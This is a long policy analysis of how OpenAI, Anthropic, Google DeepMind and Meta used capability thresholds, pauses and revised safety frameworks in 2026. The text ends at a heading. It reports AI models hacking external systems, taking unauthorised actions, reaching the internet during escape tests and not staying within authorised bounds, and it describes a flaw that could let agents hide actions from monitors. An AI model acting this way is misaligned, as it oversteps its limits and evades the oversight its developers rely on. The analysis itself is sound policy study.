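The incident probably had more to do with the two-week training pause, because the pause covered OpenAI's latest models in general. The hold on the largest run is harder to attribute. OpenAI wanted a more secure training environment and more evidence that its models were aligned before it went ahead, and either event could have led it to want both.

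The threshold also affected how OpenAI treated internal use. In February, the company argued that its framework did not require safeguards for internal use of GPT-5.3-Codex. For Astra, it accepted that the framework did require them, given the model's cyber skills and ability to act autonomously. It introduced alignment tests that a new Astra model must pass before staff can use it, and it restricts their use for a period afterward.

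The threshold was probably one cause of the restrictions on Astra, but not the main cause of the two-week training pause. A company whose models have just attacked someone else's systems has good reason to be careful with a more capable model, whatever its framework says, so OpenAI would probably still have done much of the security work without the threshold. But it would have had less reason to apply extra rules to Astra in particular, or to tell the public about a preliminary test result within a day.

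A sceptic could also argue that declaring Astra Critical stopped very little, because OpenAI had by then restarted its largest training run and judged the safeguards good enough for release. On Fortune's reading of the framework, a firm finding on 7 August would have required OpenAI to pause the model's development. OpenAI said only that it could not rule out Critical, which let it continue the work that met its new standards while it prepared the rest. But it announced the possibility at once and accepted restrictions before it had proof, which is how a precautionary rule should work.

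### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected users access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's cyber skills. No threshold required this restriction, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy no longer listed cyber operations. In August, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that Anthropic was still working on new benchmarks for the latest cyber capabilities.

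Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter article critical of Anthropic, cites an October post by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That is about four months, longer than any of the training pauses. The estimate of the lost lead is his own, made months later, and nobody outside the company can measure how much it gave up.

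If Anthropic limited access to a model with worrying cyber skills when no threshold required it, OpenAI might also have limited Astra's advanced functions without a threshold. Those limits are therefore weaker evidence of the threshold's influence than they first appear. OpenAI's extra controls on its own staff and training are better evidence, because companies have less commercial reason to restrict work that the public never sees.

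### Pauses and delays after incidents and tests

Anthropic also interrupted training that summer. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. Two weeks later, Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reported that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic attributed the pause to two incidents reported in late July, one involving unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5. It paused because of what the models had done, and the decision did not depend on finding that they had become capable enough to cross a threshold.

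OpenAI paused training again in September after one of its research models gained limited access to the internet. This pause was slightly shorter than the one in August but broader, covering both reinforcement learning and internal inference with its frontier models. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, work resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

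Before restarting training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including some that let them reach the live internet. The company fixed these flaws and improved its systems for monitoring agents and shutting them down. It also blocked internet access during training, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported.

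Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

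OpenAI attributed the September pause to the incident, and no threshold triggered it. But if the research model was as capable as Astra, the framework already required adequate safeguards during its development, and the incident was evidence that they were inadequate. In that case, the Critical level might have required OpenAI to stop at least some of the work, even though the company did not learn of the problem through a threshold.

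The Critical level may also have influenced the decision on Astra's successor. Late in September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. This is an alignment result, since it concerns what the model tends to do with its abilities, and a capability threshold alone would not detect it.

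However, OpenAI had written on 1 September that models with Astra's cyber skills need a very high standard of alignment. A model that can break into hardened systems could do much more serious damage by ignoring its instructions than a weak model could. OpenAI may have been less willing to accept the test result because it had already classified Astra as Critical.

Meta's case is the hardest to assess. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. Meta's framework has thresholds for cyberattacks, but those concerns could have been about a failed threshold test, an ordinary software flaw or the company's reputation.

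### Anthropic's delay before training

Anthropic next delayed a model that it had not yet begun to train. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, its chief executive said that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", but that companies needed to slow down enough to develop it safely. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage about Anthropic's own delay. The company had moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, from November to January because it wanted at least six more weeks to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment.

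Amodei said Anthropic delayed training the next generation because it had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security first. He said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. A test result for the new model could not have prompted it, because the model had not been trained yet. Early supporters of thresholds had hoped for this kind of preparation, but Anthropic based the decision on its leaders' judgement and did not tie it to a capability threshold.

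Anthropic made other changes alongside the delay. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reported that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, and was moving more than 100 others. The company had also begun requiring tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Smaller-scale research and development continued. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Tech Trenches says this hold applied to some newer models until Anthropic improved its classifiers against misuse.

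Amodei considers six weeks a substantial sacrifice because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, for example, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of its lead. How much ground it actually loses depends on what its rivals do in the meantime. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley suggested that OpenAI had lost about as much time that autumn to its own safety problems. If so, Anthropic may have lost little ground to OpenAI.

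Outsiders also cannot easily check whether the delay was real. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. Another commenter, Archimedes, wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of their training anyway.

The best evidence for the delay comes from Anthropic's stock market listing. According to the newsletter Tech Trenches, Anthropic told prospective investors in a 26 October filing with US regulators that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. Companies can face legal trouble for false statements in such a filing, and even this critical newsletter accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something. The filing also shows that the decision came at least five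 weeks before the essay, but not that the original schedule was realistic.

The delay does not seem to have hurt Anthropic with investors. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay. The rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the essay, because index funds had to buy the shares at the close that day. Anthropic had also kept selling new products, releasing Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

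Anthropic's threshold for AI research is the one that might have influenced the decision. A model can meet it by doubling the pace of progress, and what METR described a few weeks before the essay sounds close to that. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and it believed that much of the acceleration came from AI itself.

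METR's estimate is still some distance from the threshold. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, while the threshold concerns AI progress in general and requires AI to account for the whole doubling. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI was responsible for 70% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.3, so AI would have made progress about 1.5 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.3). Anthropic may have become more cautious because it was getting closer to the threshold, but Amodei did not give that as the reason for the delay.

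### The 14-day wait

Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that outperforms existing ones before letting its researchers use it to improve the abilities of later models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei sees this as a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance. The wait gives researchers time to study the new model. During that time, they can also use it for security and safety research if Anthropic has found it safe for internal use.

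This is an if-then commitment with an unusual capability threshold, which depends on whether a model is better than the existing ones rather than whether it can do something dangerous. If a new model is very capable but slightly worse than the best one available, Anthropic could immediately use it to develop its successor. The company also has to decide which research counts as safety and which as capability, and the two overlap. For instance, a better way to find a model's mistakes could make the next model both safer and more capable.

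Critics think the 14-day wait in Anthropic's experiment is far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagines six more generations of Claude after recursive self-improvement takes off. Waiting 14 days for each would add 84 days. Amodei himself wants the law to require 60 to 90 days for each model that brings a large gain in capability, roughly four to six times as long.

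Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called the essay a step in the right direction but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He thinks this would probably require an international agreement, because the US lead over China is much shorter than that. If he is right, a delay of a few weeks gives researchers time to run more tests but not to solve the problems they are likely to find.

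### How the cases compare

| Case | Trigger | Did a capability threshold require it? | Length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Astra work below the new security standard | Threshold | Yes | From 7 August, varying by workload | Each workload met the standard |
| OpenAI, reinforcement learning, August | Mostly the incident | Perhaps in part | Two weeks | Stronger security and wider monitoring |
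| OpenAI, largest training run | Incident and threshold | Perhaps in part | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements |
| OpenAI, Astra's advanced cyber functions | Threshold | Yes, in the sense that release needed sufficient safeguards | From 3 September | OpenAI planned wider access for defenders |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | Executive judgement about cyber skills | No | February to June, by Amodei's account | Not known |
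| Anthropic, training of unreleased models | Incidents | No | Several weeks | Not known |
| OpenAI, training and internal inference, September | Incident | Possibly, but it was not the trigger | 11 days | Escape tests, repairs and a bar on internet access |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Alignment result | No, though the Critical level may have raised the standard | October release dropped | Not known |
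| Meta, Muse model | Safety and security concerns | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Anthropic, next model's pretraining | Executive judgement | No | At least six weeks | Restart planned for January if Anthropic is satisfied |

The delays of known length that came from executive judgement lasted longer than OpenAI's training pauses. There are too few cases to conclude much from this, and the companies gave up different things. Anthropic could earn money from its other models while it held Mythos back, whereas OpenAI's September pause interrupted research across its most capable models. After an incident, a company also has a specific fault to repair, so it can be fairly clear when work may resume, but the end point is less obvious when the goal is "better alignment".

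### Preparation and its limits

Thresholds probably made some of the later decisions easier. By the time OpenAI stopped work in September, it had spent weeks sorting research workloads by risk and building monitors that could alert staff to stop them. Some of that work came from the July incident, but the Critical level had extended it to everything Astra did with tools. OpenAI had also begun testing the alignment of new Astra models before its staff could use them. These measures made it better placed to notice the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra and act on it.

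The Hugging Face incident is the strongest evidence against relying on capability thresholds alone. Astra was the first model that OpenAI designated as Critical, so the models involved in July had not been developed under the stricter controls that this level requires. They still caused a serious incident. Either OpenAI had set the threshold for those controls too high, or it had underestimated how much the danger depended on a model's behaviour and the security of its surroundings. OpenAI concluded in August that it needed an approach beyond its existing framework, and began to rewrite the framework.

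A company can delay training without having promised to. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind, but it still postponed pretraining later that year. Without such a commitment, though, outsiders have less to hold the company to when it wants to start again. Amodei says Anthropic will extend the delay if its security and alignment work falls short by January, but Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic alone decides what counts as ready.

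## How have developers revised their thresholds, and what has replaced them?

In the autumn of 2026, people were still arguing about the February rewrite in which Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause.

Developers expected to revise their first frameworks. They wrote them before they had models near the thresholds, and both Anthropic and OpenAI called theirs living documents. But a company can also revise a threshold because a model is about to reach it and the promised response has become inconvenient. The timing of a change and the company's stated reasons help show whether it was correcting a mistake or avoiding a commitment, although a convenient change may still be correct.

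### Anthropic's versions

Anthropic keeps a public log of its changes, which makes its policy the easiest to trace.

| Version | Main changes | Looser or tighter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Defined ASL-2 and ASL-3, with a promise to pause if safeguards fell behind | Starting point |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Tests every six months instead of three, a wider clause about rivals, no promise to define ASL-4 before reaching ASL-3 | Mostly looser |
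| 2.1, March 2025 | A new threshold for helping state weapons programmes, and two separate thresholds for AI research | Tighter |
| 2.2, May 2025 | More insiders excluded from the ASL-3 security standard | Looser |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No promise to pause, fewer binding safeguards, new public reports and goals | Looser on safeguards, tighter on disclosure |
| 3.1, April 2026 | A more exact threshold for AI research | A clarification, by Anthropic's account |
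| 3.2, April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Tighter |
| 3.3, May 2026 | A revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Unclear |
| 3.4, July 2026 | AI that only keeps progress at its usual pace does not count as accelerating it | Looser than one possible reading |

With version 2.0 of its safety framework, Anthropic published a list of the ways it had fallen short of version 1.0. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques. It then doubled the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that testers would otherwise have to rush. That is far more time than a three-day delay called for, though better elicitation may well be worth the longer wait.

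Anthropic dropped a more important promise in the same revision. In 2023, it had said it would define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, so that it would never train models at one level without knowing what the next would require. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without keeping this promise. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that its current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4. However, the original promise had also covered early-warning tests for those thresholds, which the current policy lacked.

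Anthropic had made that change seven months before Opus 4, so it was not a last-minute adjustment for that launch. But Obsolete found that the main version history did not mention that the promise had been removed. Readers could find the removal only in a separate document that marked every change to the text.

Version 2.2 came much closer to a model launch. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard specifies which potential thieves the company must protect its model weights against. Version 2.1 explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised" insiders, while version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. The standard therefore no longer required protection against an engineer with access to the weights who decides to sell them to a criminal group.

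Anthropic made this change on 14 May 2025 and released Opus 4 eight days later. It had already decided to apply ASL-3 to its next frontier model, so it knew the standard would soon take effect. In its public notice, Anthropic called the revision minor and gave no reason, referring readers to a changelog in the policy. The requirement may have been unrealistic, because it is very hard to defend against people who need access to do their jobs. But Anthropic narrowed it only when it was about to apply. Of the company's revisions, this one looks most like an adjustment to fit a particular launch.

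### What version 3.0 changed

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of the policy removed this language. It is now unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it could not meet its remaining commitments, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI.

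Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Its tests had not clearly shown whether its models had crossed the thresholds, US politics had turned towards competitiveness and away from safety rules, and one company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that judged protection against top-priority operations by the most capable cyber institutions to be "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but it said that would undermine the policy's intended spirit.

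Anthropic divided its safeguards into two lists. One contains what it will do regardless of what its rivals do, such as keeping at least its ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds. The other contains recommendations for the whole industry, including security strong enough to stop state-level attackers from stealing weights. Anthropic had previously presented some of these recommendations as its own commitments, but now says it will strive to advance them. No existing safeguard became weaker, as Williams and Freund stress, but the company no longer has to build the stronger protections it had promised for later models.

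Anthropic also changed its thresholds for AI research. Under version 2.2, a model reached the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The company then had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from a model with misaligned goals and explaining how it had reduced them. A model reached the upper threshold, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically accelerate progress. Version 3.0 replaced both with a single threshold close to the upper one, at which AI compresses two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. A model that could do a junior researcher's whole job but made overall progress only 1.5 times as fast would have crossed the old lower threshold but would not cross the new one.

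Anthropic abandoned the AI R&D-4 threshold when its models were close to reaching it. Two weeks earlier, the company had written that confidently ruling out AI R&D-4 was becoming increasingly difficult. The change spared it little immediate work, because it was already writing sabotage risk reports as a precaution. The larger effect was to remove AI R&D-5's requirement for at least the ASL-4 security standard against state-level theft.

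Version 3.0 also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy, along with references to cyber operations. Anthropic did not explain why, but Williams and Freund suggest that it may now think these risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Cyber operations had never had a formal threshold, only a promise of "active assessment", so removing them changed less than it seems to. But when Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview two months later, it had no published cyber threshold to guide the restrictions or let outsiders check them.

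Some changes made the policy stricter. Anthropic added a threshold for high-stakes sabotage, which covers a model that has wide access to sensitive assets and could interfere with how developers train or use its successors. It also promised to make a significant effort to match any rival's safeguards that it knows to be more effective, if it can do so at a similar cost.

### Clarifications after February

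In April, Anthropic explained that its AI research threshold refers to the pace of progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. It said this did not significantly change the policy, but the two measures can differ a lot.

If, as before, developers' computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms each triple in a normal year, the total gain is ninefold. If AI then makes researchers twice as productive, so that they find two years' worth of efficiency gains in one, the algorithms become nine times as efficient. Computing power still only triples, so the total gain is 27-fold. That is a year and a half of normal progress (9^1.5 = 27), which is below the threshold. Anyone who took version 3.0 to be about productivity would have said the company had crossed it.

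In the May revision, Anthropic changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to "better track the threat model of concern". It did not say in its public summary whether a model would now reach the threshold sooner or later. A month later, it found, with uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5 was below the threshold. When a company rewords a threshold a few weeks before making a close decision about it, readers need to know whether the model would have reached the threshold under the old wording, and the company could easily publish its findings under both.

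### Clauses about rivals

Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception, so version 3.0 is less of a break with the past than it first appears. A footnote in version 1.0 allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Williams and Freund quote the footnote's example, in which "a clearly bad actor" is scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe is imminent, and AI could help to prevent it.

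Version 2.0 made the exception much wider. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. The other developer no longer had to be malicious, and a catastrophe no longer had to be imminent. If Anthropic lowered its safeguards, it would also have to put significant effort into persuading the US government to act.

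Suppose Anthropic is about to train a model that requires protection against theft by states, and a competitor with ordinary security is three months behind. Under version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic would have to build the protection or wait. Under version 2.0, it could go ahead with weaker security by arguing that the competitor was on track to pass the same threshold. Under version 3.0, it would not need an exception, because the stronger security is only a recommendation. As Williams and Freund read the policy, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and would lower them if rivals did not match them, but now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

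Both rules depend on what rivals do, but the starting point still matters. If two developers each promise strong safeguards unless the other is seen to lack them, and both begin with strong safeguards, neither has a reason to change. If each instead promises to adopt strong safeguards once the other has, and both begin with weak ones, they can keep their promises forever without improving anything. Anthropic's offer to match better safeguards makes this second outcome less likely, but it applies only when the cost is similar, and the safeguards at issue are expensive.

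OpenAI added its milder clause about rivals in April 2025. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company said it would confirm the change in risk, announce any adjustment, assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective" than the rival's. The clause applies only if the rival has actually released something, so in this respect it is narrower than Anthropic's second version. It also sets a minimum level of protection, but a company could meet it with safeguards only slightly stronger than a careless rival's.

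In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind said that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others across the field adopted similar ones.

Clauses that let a developer lower its protections because of a rival can allow weak safeguards to spread, since the next developer can cite both companies. No company has publicly invoked such a clause to weaken a safeguard. Anthropic instead rewrote its policy, and it explained the decision mostly by citing the kind of competition from rivals that the clause anticipated.

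### The dispute over version 3.0

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, had also written the Carnegie Endowment's primer on if-then commitments. He does not think a promise to pause unilaterally was ever a good idea, and he regrets that the original policy gave such a strong impression of making one. He says a voluntary pause was never central to the plan.

He argues against the promise partly because he doubts that a lone pause would achieve much. If Anthropic stopped while its evidence of danger was still ambiguous, he expects that governments would find the pause alarmist, some rivals would see an opportunity, and the company would lose influence as it fell behind. He also argues that protecting weights against the best-resourced states could mean halting development for years, or offering models only in very limited settings. Williams and Freund report that he also stresses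 how much effort the ASL-3 protections took and doubts that sufficient regulation is coming.

Karnofsky thinks that if Anthropic would not stop, it should admit this in advance. Staff can then plan for safeguards they have a chance of building, instead of standards that nobody expects to meet. He wants goals to be ambitious but achievable, and cites the jailbreak defences built for ASL-3 as an example that worked.

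Critics reply that a company has not committed itself if it can change the terms once they become burdensome. A promise to pause at a threshold matters only when the company would rather continue. If its leaders may drop the promise whenever they think pausing unwise, the threshold adds nothing to their judgment at the time. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", and says that readers must therefore decide how much they trust the company.

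Karnofsky's best answer is that a promise can affect what a company does even if the company can break it, because companies will work to avoid falling publicly short of their own standards. The record of ASL-3 supports him, since Anthropic built costly classifiers when it could have edited its policy instead. But this pressure seems to have a limit, since it did not get Anthropic to keep a promise that might have required it to stop for years.

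Critics also object to Anthropic's argument that it must stay near the front because less responsible developers would otherwise lead. Its claim to be more responsible depends on how it behaves, and each safeguard it gives up to keep pace makes it less different from those rivals. Mowshowitz finds it surprising that Anthropic would not try very hard to meet the standards it recommends to everyone else. Anthropic says the industry needs those standards to keep risks low, so anything less from the company would presumably leave the risk too high.

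Williams and Freund viewed version 3.0 rather negatively at first but became more positive as they studied it. They compare three options Anthropic had. It could have kept the promise, paused and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise but used the exception about rivals, which would have tempted it to argue that its own models added little risk. Or it could have dropped the promise, explained why and offered something in return. They prefer the third option because they think honesty about constraints is better than "commitments that won't be followed in practice".

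They still think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible signal of danger, and they doubt that a published admission of high risk would provoke the same reaction. They also worry that other companies will cite Anthropic's example to justify weakening their own promises, without offering new disclosures in exchange. They think Anthropic could have offered more without slowing down, such as promising a minimum budget for its safety goals or requiring its board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability. They add that if collective action is the problem, the company should push harder for regulation.

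They accept the change partly because they believe Anthropic was unlikely to pause anyway. However, Anthropic delayed pretraining later that year, when it no longer had to, which showed that it would slow down by itself for at least six weeks. That is far shorter than the years that Karnofsky feared, but the company could promise a delay of intermediate length, such as a fixed waiting period when safeguards are late.

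By October, critics and defenders were arguing as much about Anthropic's conduct as about the text of its policy. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz describes an exchange in which the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed version 3.0 among his reasons for doubting the company. Amodei answered with a list of costly decisions, including very strict biology filters and the delay to Mythos. These decisions are fair evidence of the company's intentions, but outsiders cannot learn from them what it will do when the next model is ready, as they were supposed to be able to from a commitment.

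### OpenAI's two revisions

OpenAI gave some notice of its first major revision. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said it was refining its risk thresholds and planned to publish a new version that year. It published the new framework on 15 April, a day before releasing its o3 model.

OpenAI's 2023 framework rated each model Low, Medium, High or Critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI could release a model only if its rating with safeguards in place was Medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that rating was High or lower. The 2025 version kept only the High and Critical levels and attached safeguards to each.

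Dropping the two lower levels changed little, because OpenAI could already release models at those levels. The effect of the new safeguards rule is less clear. OpenAI previously had to show that safeguards had brought a model's risk down to a named level, but now it has to judge that they sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. The new rule better suits a model such as ChatGPT agent, whose abilities stay the same however well OpenAI monitors its users, but it leaves more to the company's judgement because no level defines "sufficient".

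OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its framework is easier to call a loosening. Under the old framework, a model was Critical if its content could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet its new criteria for severe harm and said it would address it through other policies, such as limits on political campaigning with its products. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz accepts that society will have to deal with much of the problem, but argues that this does not excuse OpenAI from tracking it. Usage rules can limit what customers do with a persuasive model, but they do not require OpenAI to test how persuasive its next model is or to hold it back if the results are alarming.

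When OpenAI revised its framework, it already expected its models to reach the High threshold in biology soon. It kept a recognizable version of that threshold and applied the new safeguards to ChatGPT agent three months later. In biology, the revision probably helped the company prepare for the threshold rather than avoid it.

OpenAI began the second revision in August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach and the warning about Astra. It said much of the framework dated from 2023 and its models were now approaching or crossing thresholds first outlined that year. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company was building in safeguards earlier, monitoring more of its development process and applying stricter protections when it scaled up the later stages of training.

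OpenAI tightened its practice before revising its written framework, while Anthropic loosened its written requirements before they could affect its practice. OpenAI's order is better for safety in the short run, but it left outsiders spending the autumn of 2026 comparing the company's decisions with a document it had declared out of date. In November, OpenAI described its new procedures in detail, but it is unclear whether it has finished rewriting the framework or where the new thresholds will be.

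### Google DeepMind's additions

Google DeepMind has revised its framework mostly by adding to it. The first version left the choice of safeguards to the company. The February 2025 version recommended a security level for each Critical Capability Level and set out a procedure for deciding, before a release, whether safeguards were adequate. It also covered deceptive alignment, in which a model deliberately undermines human control.

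Version 3.0 of Google's Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which covers models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. OpenAI had removed a threshold for a similar danger five months earlier. The two companies had access to much the same research on persuasion, so the difference probably reflects their views of what a framework is for more than any new evidence. Version 3.0 also extended Google's safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

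Most of these changes tightened the framework, but the condition about rivals did not. Google still decides whether a model has reached a level and whether its own response is adequate, so a longer list of thresholds does not necessarily lead to stricter decisions.

### Risk Reports

Anthropic has replaced its promise to pause with a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. Unlike a system card, the report covers all the company's public models together, and any internal model that could pose significant extra risk. Anthropic has to explain how each danger could arise, what protections it has, how much risk remains and why it decided to continue.

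The report influences decisions because senior people must sign an explicit judgement, but no stated level of risk requires the company to stop. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust might still refuse to approve a report that relied on the argument that marginal risk is low, or governments might react to what they read.

The first two reports contained information that a threshold decision would not have revealed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the August 2026 report, in which Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed an internal model that it did not plan to release, and admitted that its biological weapons classifiers had not covered a large body of contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026.

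That lapse also matters for judging the older system, because the classifiers were the most visible result of the ASL-3 threshold and outsiders had no way of knowing about the gap in them for eleven months. Contractors are fewer and easier to identify than the public, so the danger was probably smaller than you would guess from the number of conversations. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz says he was wrong to be sceptical of these reports. He found some of the disclosures alarming but thought Anthropic had not been obliged to make them.

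Outside review has also had some effect. Anthropic asked METR to review the section of its February 2026 risk report on automated research, although its policy did not yet require a review. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that these risks were very low. Anthropic then planned changes to the public text, and METR (2026) took them into account in an updated review. A critic with access can therefore get a weak argument rewritten, but nothing in the process would have stopped Anthropic from using the model in the meantime.

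Anthropic must obtain an outside review only when a model is "highly capable" and the public report is significantly redacted. To count as highly capable, a model must be able to automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that affect international security. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to ask for a review before those conditions are met, which gives someone other than the company's executives a way to start one.

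### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The company does not treat them as hard commitments, but says it will grade its own progress openly and that falling short would "reflect poorly" on it. The Roadmap is meant to keep the pressure that thresholds put on staff, without the threat of a halt.

Some goals are easy to meet, such as Anthropic's promise to launch ambitious security research projects. The company reported in April that it had met this goal by launching them, and replaced it with more detailed goals for the projects themselves. In February, it set a more demanding goal, which was to develop an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme. It gave itself until 1 January 2027 and expressed only moderate confidence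 that it would succeed. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run between April and September.

This goal worked much as Anthropic had hoped. It specified a result, a date and a standard of comparison, and the company met it almost three months early. However, Anthropic ran the comparison itself and chose a goal that it thought it could reach. The Roadmap is based on the protection the company can build in the time available, rather than on what a dangerous model needs, as a threshold would be. If that protection falls short of what the model needs, the Roadmap has no mechanism for delaying the model.

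EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Roadmap of 19 October includes a plan for a new policy framework on the speed of research. The company now thinks that rules about releasing dangerous models may also need to address how fast development proceeds.

### OpenAI's safety cases

Under OpenAI's newer approach, a model can still fail a safety review. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to customers. A model has to pass a review before it moves from one stage to the next, and OpenAI has introduced safety cases as part of the process.

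A safety case requires the developer to argue from evidence that a model is safe enough for a particular use, so ambiguous results count against the model. Under a capability threshold, testers instead look for evidence that the model is dangerous, and ambiguous results lead to arguments about whether it has crossed the threshold.

Suppose OpenAI wants to let its staff use a new model to write code. OpenAI might argue in its safety case that the model stays within its instructions, that monitors would notice if it did not, and that limits on its access would contain the damage. If tests show that the model can hide its intentions from the monitors, the claim about monitors fails. OpenAI must then improve the monitors, restrict the model's access further or keep the model in the research stage.

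During training, when OpenAI knows least about a model's behaviour, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. As the model gains wider access, the case for its safety has to depend more on its alignment. This kind of review can therefore catch the sort of problem that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra.

The weak point is that OpenAI has not published a standard for what counts as sufficient protection. Outsiders therefore cannot predict which models will pass, and a company in a hurry could accept a weaker argument than it did the year before. OpenAI both writes the case and judges whether the combined protections are sufficient. Its Safety Advisory Group may review the decision, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

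### A threshold met by forecast

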